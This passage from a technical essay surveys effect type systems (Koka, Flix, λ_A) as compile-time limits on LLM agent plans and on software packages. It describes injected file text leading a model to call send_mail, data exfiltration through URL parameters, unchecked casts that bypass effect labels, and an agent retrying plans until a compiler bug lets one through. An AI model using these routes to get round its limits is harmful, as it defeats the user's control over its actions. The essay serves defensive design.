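| Second row, then trained to prefer good calls over bad ones | 67.1% | 5 |

The model seems to have learned to request confirmation before using particular office tools, without connecting this to their effects. In most versions, it was given only the tools' names, descriptions and parameters, not their effect labels. Adding the labels reduced unconfirmed calls only from 24 to 19, which could be due to chance. Training the model to prefer good calls made it more careful, but it then solved fewer tasks than the original model.

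Three other small models showed the same pattern. Their unconfirmed calls in the shop rose from 1, 2 and 2 to 45, 6 and 39. But the untrained versions solved less than 15% of the shop tasks, so they had fewer opportunities to make this mistake.

A type checker doesn't depend on familiar names. A rule that covers every tool labelled `destructive` also covers a tool added to the agent today, provided that somebody labelled it correctly. The results therefore favour a check outside the model, at least for small models. Kovalenko and Redchych tested no models with more than four billion parameters, and larger ones may apply what they learn more broadly.

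Their count is also a poor measure of the quality of a confirmation, because the simulated user agrees to every proposal it recognizes, even if the agent has chosen the wrong meeting or order. ETAS contracts have a similar weakness because they ignore the person's answer.

### Errors in configuration files

Many agents start from a configuration file that specifies a model, its instructions, its tools and a maximum number of steps. In *λ_A*, Liu (2026) defines a typed language for such agents and derives a checker from it. Liu collected 835 configurations from GitHub and found at least one error in 786 (94.1%). The most common errors were a missing tool for ending the agent's loop (483 configurations), missing instructions (282) and a missing model (51).

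The 94.1% of agents with these errors may still work. More than half of the configurations were for CrewAI, a framework in which programmers define the tools in Python code instead of the configuration file. Of the 483 agents without a tool for ending the loop, 300 used frameworks that end it automatically and another 95 had a step limit, which left 88 with no apparent way to stop.

Liu also checked 50 of the errors by hand, none from CrewAI configurations, and found that only 27 (54%) were real. For the other 23, the missing information was in Python code or in settings outside the file. When the checker also read the Python code, 96% of the errors it still reported in this sample were real, and 100% in a larger sample of 175. Liu calls this share the checker's precision, which is a different measure from the precision of an effect row.

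An effect checker would have the same problem with scattered information, with worse consequences. If it read only the configuration file, it could miss a tool that the Python code adds, and would then infer an unsound row.

The types in λ_A don't include effects. Liu sketches an extension with labels for model calls and memory, but it gives all tools the same label, `io`. `read_file` and `send_mail` would then have the same label, much as they would under `wild` in Links. One planned use of the extension is to replace real model calls with simulated ones in tests. *Composable Effect Handling for Programming LLM-integrated Scripts* (Wang, 2025) does this in Python with handlers but without effect types. Wang measured speed and found that running model calls in parallel made one program more than ten times faster.

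Liu leaves effect-polymorphic combinators to future work. These are functions that build larger agents from smaller ones and take on the smaller agents' effects. Without them, λ_A has no counterpart to the types that Koka gives `retry` and `for_each`.

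## Closed rows as limits on an agent

An inferred row only describes a plan's effects. To limit them, someone must declare a closed row at a boundary, such as in the type of the function that runs the plan. If the plan's inferred row has a label that the declared row lacks, the plan doesn't compile, so none of it runs.

Madsen's *Effectful Programming in the Flix Programming Language* gives the example of a function that declares no effects but prints a greeting. The Flix compiler rejects it with the error "Unable to unify the effects: 'Pure' and 'IO'". The same check applies to callbacks passed to Flix's logging function. According to *Taming Impurity with Polymorphic Effects*, this function accepts only pure callbacks, so switching logging off can't change what else a program does.

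A declaration limits a plan only if the plan's author can't edit the declaration. Flix requires a signature for every top-level function, but a model that writes both the signature and the body can add `IO` to the signature. The closed row therefore belongs in code that the model can't change, usually in the type of a higher-order tool that takes the plan as a callback.

### Koka's `tiersplit`

Leijen uses closed rows in this way to split a web program into a server part and a client part, which runs in the browser. Writing both parts as one program lets them share functions and message types. The risk is that the client part calls a library function that works only on the server, perhaps because it writes to a log file. The function `tiersplit` prevents this with its type, shown here in simplified form:

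```
alias server = io
alias client = <dom, div>

tiersplit : (() -> server ((a -> server ()) -> server (b -> server ())),
             (b -> client ()) -> client (a -> client ()))
            -> io ()
```

The first argument is the server part, which `tiersplit` calls once for setup. The server part returns a function that runs for each new connection. That function receives a way to send messages of type `a` to the client, and it returns another function that handles incoming messages of type `b`. The client part does the reverse.

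Every arrow in the client part has the closed row `<dom, div>`, where `dom` covers anything that code can do to the web page. If the client part calls `print`, Koka has to fit the labels of `io` into that row. It looks for `exn`, finds only `dom` and `div` before the empty row, and reports an error. The error occurs even if the call to `print` is ten library functions deep, because each function's row includes the labels of the functions it calls. An open row, `<dom, div | e>`, would not limit the client part, because `e` would take in any missing labels.

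The server part can't change the web page, since `io` doesn't include `dom`. The types also stop the two parts from sharing memory. Each part can use local variables, because Koka removes their state label. If the client part uses a variable from outside, the label stays, and `<dom, div>` doesn't include it.

### A sub-agent that may only read

The office agent could hand questions about the company's files to a sub-agent, which writes a plan for each question. This function runs the plans:

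```
fun ask_reader(plan : string -> <fs_read> string, question : string)
  plan(question)
```

| What the plan does | Inferred row | Result |
|---|---|---|
| counts the words in the question | `<>` | accepted |
| reads three files and joins them | `<fs_read>` | accepted |
| reads a file and mails it | `<fs_read, mail>` | rejected |
| reads a file and has a call to `send_mail` that never runs | `<fs_read, mail>` | rejected |

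Koka accepts the word-counting plan because it can open the plan's empty row. Flix's *Checked Type and Effect Casts* describes a cast that adds effects where Flix doesn't add them automatically. The compiler guarantees that this cast is safe.

The limit also works when a model picks the tools one at a time. The agent loop has the type `(string, list<tool<e>>) -> e string`. Under a limit of `<fs_read>`, `e` must be `<fs_read>`, so the compiler rejects any list of tools that includes `send_mail`. A sentence planted in a file may still lead the model to generate a call to `send_mail`, but the loop's list will have no tool of that name.

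### What a row variable guarantees

The sub-agent can still use `for_each`, `retry` and `fallback`, because the checker sets `e` to `<fs_read>` in each call. Nobody has to review the code of these tools first, since a row that consists only of a variable is already a strict limit. Take `retry`:

`retry : (() -> e a) -> e a`

The caller chooses `e`, so the body of `retry` must type-check for every row, including the empty one. If the body called `send_mail` itself, `retry`'s row would be `<mail | e>`. Only the callback can produce the effects in `e`, so every outside action during the call comes from it. `retry` can't intercept the callback's requests either. To handle `mail`, it would need that label in the callback's row, just as `asList` needed `yield<int>`.

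The type doesn't fix how often `retry` calls its callback, which could be ten times or never. A tool may also be free to choose the callback's arguments, as in this example:

`deliver : (string, string, (string, string) -> e ()) -> e ()`

The call `deliver(address, text, send_mail)` appears to mail a text to an address. Its row, `<mail>`, would still be correct if `deliver` sent the text to a competitor, because an address can be any string. The caller can prevent this by fixing the arguments in advance, as in `retry(fn() send_mail(address, text))`. `for_each` is more restricted than `deliver` because its items have the unknown type `a`, so it can only pass on items from the list it received.

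### Five premises

The argument that a closed row bounds an agent rests on five premises:

1. Every action on the outside world goes through an operation with a label.
2. The compiler checks all code before it runs, including code that a model writes later.
3. Inference is sound.
4. The labels are fine enough to express the policy.
5. Useful plans fit under the limit often enough that nobody widens it by habit.

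If premises 1 to 3 are true, the agent can't perform any action whose label the row lacks. Without premise 4, this may not be the protection the user wanted, and without premise 5, it may not last.

### Actions that bypass the labels

Languages with effect types usually have a way to bypass those types. *Why use an effect system?*, a discussion on a Haskell forum, contains a function that reverses a list of strings and has an ordinary pure type. Running it also prints "The missiles have been launched. Oh dear." because it uses `unsafePerformIO`, which performs an action without recording it in the type.

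Madsen's claim that programmers can't subvert Flix's effect system holds only for code without unchecked casts. Flix treats every call to Java as impure, even a call to `charAt`, which looks up a character in a string. A programmer who knows that a Java method is harmless can use an unchecked cast to mark the call as pure, but neither the compiler nor the running program can check this claim. If the programmer used the same cast on a Java method that sends mail, a plan that sends mail would have an empty set of effects. The manual page *Unchecked Type and Effect Casts* warns that the related casts between types are "very dangerous" and that programmers should normally never need them.

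Flix advises models that write Flix code to use the standard library's effects rather than call Java directly. A model can ignore this advice, so an agent's compiler should reject unchecked casts in code that a model wrote, as TACIT does, and allow them only in a small library that people have reviewed.

Some labels also allow nearly any effect. A limit that includes `Exec`, Flix's label for starting other programs, needs a sandbox too, as external commands do in TACIT.

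Calling the model is also an outside action, because the files the sub-agent shows the model may leave the office. The call needs its own label, and the user has to decide whether `ask_reader` may have that label.

### Code that arrives after the check

The compiler can't infer a row for code that doesn't exist yet. If a plan calls a tool `run_code(text)`, which runs a program that a model has just written, the text could contain anything. `run_code` can still have a definite type if it enforces a limit itself:

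`run_code : string -> <fs_read> string`

When the plan calls `run_code`, the tool compiles the model's text against the row `<fs_read>`. If the text doesn't fit the row, `run_code` returns the compiler's error message and runs nothing. The surrounding plan can therefore rely on `<fs_read>` as the limit on the code's effects, whatever the model writes.

Checking a plan should take far less time than the model takes to write it. Madsen reports that the front end of the Flix compiler, which includes the type checker, processes 140,382 lines per second on an Apple M2 Pro. At that rate, a fifty-line plan would take less than a millisecond, although the compiler also has to load the libraries.

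A tool on someone else's MCP server is harder to limit. Its owner can change the code at any time, and the agent's compiler has no access to it. The tool's label is only a promise by the owner, so a cautious user would give the tool the row ⊤, which no closed limit admits.

### Mistakes in the compiler

The soundness proofs cover small core languages, but an agent depends on a complete compiler, which may have bugs. In May 2024, the Flix developer mlutze (2024) and others discussed on GitHub why some of the compiler's tests failed only on some runs. One suggestion was that the compiler sometimes gave expressions the wrong effects, which caused the optimizer to make errors. The tests seemed to pass with the optimizer switched off. One participant proposed a separate verifier to reject programs with illegal effects.

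A human programmer is unlikely to hit such a bug exactly where it hides a forbidden message. The risk is higher with an agent that rewrites a rejected plan until it compiles, because the agent keeps whichever version the compiler accepts.

A second check at run time reduces this risk. Before each tool call, the program that runs the plan can look up the tool's label in the declared row. This lookup doesn't depend on inference, so the same bug is unlikely to affect both checks. The compiler's check is still useful because it rejects a bad plan before its first step runs.

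### Labels that are too broad

Flix has eight built-in effects for actions: `Env`, `Exec`, `FsRead`, `FsWrite`, `Net`, `NonDet`, `Sys` and `IO`. `Net` covers both looking up the weather and uploading the customer list. Even a tool that only fetches web pages can leak data. If the sub-agent's limit were `<fs_read, net>`, it could read a password and call `web_get(site + password)`, and the site's owner would find the password in the server log.

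The label `mail` has the same weakness, because it doesn't show who receives the message. Programmers can fix this by defining a narrower operation, `mail_staff(name, text)`, which takes a colleague's name instead of an address. A handler outside the limit looks up the name in the staff list and calls `send_mail`. Under the limit `<fs_read, mail_staff>`, the sub-agent can write to colleagues but can't call `send_mail` directly. The staff list becomes part of the policy, so the sub-agent must not be able to change it.

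This method works for policies about recipients, folders or websites that someone can list in advance. It doesn't control what a message contains, so the sub-agent could still send everyone's salary details to a colleague. A row also doesn't record the order of actions, so a rule such as "ask before sending" needs a contract like those in ETAS.

Many everyday rules do fit labels, however. The 59 code fragments published with *With or Without You Programming with Effect Exclusion* (2023) come from open-source projects, and each has a comment indicating that some function should not have a particular effect. The researchers turned each comment into a rule that the Flix compiler enforces.

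### Limits that people widen

A limit is useless if the user adds a label whenever the compiler rejects a plan. False labels make this more likely, because they cause the compiler to reject harmless plans. Long plans also make it more likely, because each added stage can bring into the row a label that the limit lacks. After several pointless rejections, a user may allow all ten labels and stop reading the error messages.

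There seem to be no published figures on how often this happens with effect limits. Koka programmers often wrote closed rows where open ones would have been more general, which suggests that people easily make rows too tight.

The best safeguard is to send the error message to the model first, so that it can try to write a narrower plan and the user has to decide only if that fails. This should often work, because many models pick more powerful tools than they need, and TACIT's agents usually fixed rejected snippets.

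When a plan needs another label, the user can allow it for that task only. Splitting the work between sub-agents also helps. If one reads and another sends mail, the user doesn't have to widen the reader's limit when a task needs a new mail tool.

### Limits on software packages

Software packages raise the same problem as plans written by a model, because programmers run strangers' code, usually without having read it. One line in a project can bring in several packages. In an example from Flix's *Package Management*, a program that depends on `museum` also gets four other Flix packages and a Java library.

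Most package managers generate a lock file. According to *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (2025), this file records the exact version of every dependency, which helps verify that nobody has tampered with the code. But an upgrade replaces those versions, and the version numbers don't show what the new code may do.

Researchers at Aarhus University extended Flix with a package manager that takes effects into account. The OOPSLA programming conference scheduled their talk about it for October 2026. The package manager uses effect lock files to enforce what they call effect-safe upgrades. The basic idea is that a new version should not bring in effects that the program hadn't already accepted. With the office agent's functions, such a check would work like this:

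| Function | Old row | New row | Upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| `trim` | `<>` | `<net>` | rejected |
| `for_each` | `e` | `<net \| e>` | rejected |
| `get_page` | `<fs_read, net>` | `<fs_read>` | accepted |
| `web_get` | `<net>` | `<net>`, but it now sends copies to an attacker | accepted |

The lock file needs row variables, as the row for `for_each` shows. A plain list of labels would have to include everything any callback might do, and a new `net` label could go unnoticed in that list.

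Java code can do things that Flix's effects don't record, so the package manager also classifies packages as secure, trusted or unsafe. The category controls a package's access to Java's class library and to the Java virtual machine, which runs Flix programs.

The researchers tested the idea with a case study of 51 past attacks from the malware collection that Ohm, Plate and colleagues (2020) describe in *Backstabber's Knife Collection*. They judged that their package manager would likely have prevented 48 of them, or 94%. This judgment is weaker evidence than a count of attacks that the system actually stopped.

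The other three show that the method is not a complete defence, even by the researchers' own assessment. A check that compares only labels misses any attack that needs no new labels, such as the altered `web_get`. An upgrade check also has no safe version to compare against if a package was malicious from its first version. The user then needs a limit from another source, such as a closed row on the function that calls the package.

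Type checking also can't stop code that the package manager runs before the compiler starts. In *NodeShield*'s (2025) collection of malicious JavaScript packages, 1,594 attacked during installation and only 41 when a program used them.

NodeShield enforces its limits while programs run. In its evaluation on 67 malware samples from 46 packages, it could have prevented 66 of the attacks. For packages that were malicious as a whole, the evaluation tested both a list of abilities inferred from the malicious version itself and a limit that granted no abilities at all. An inferred list may include exactly what the attack needs, so it protects the user only if somebody compares it with what the package should do.
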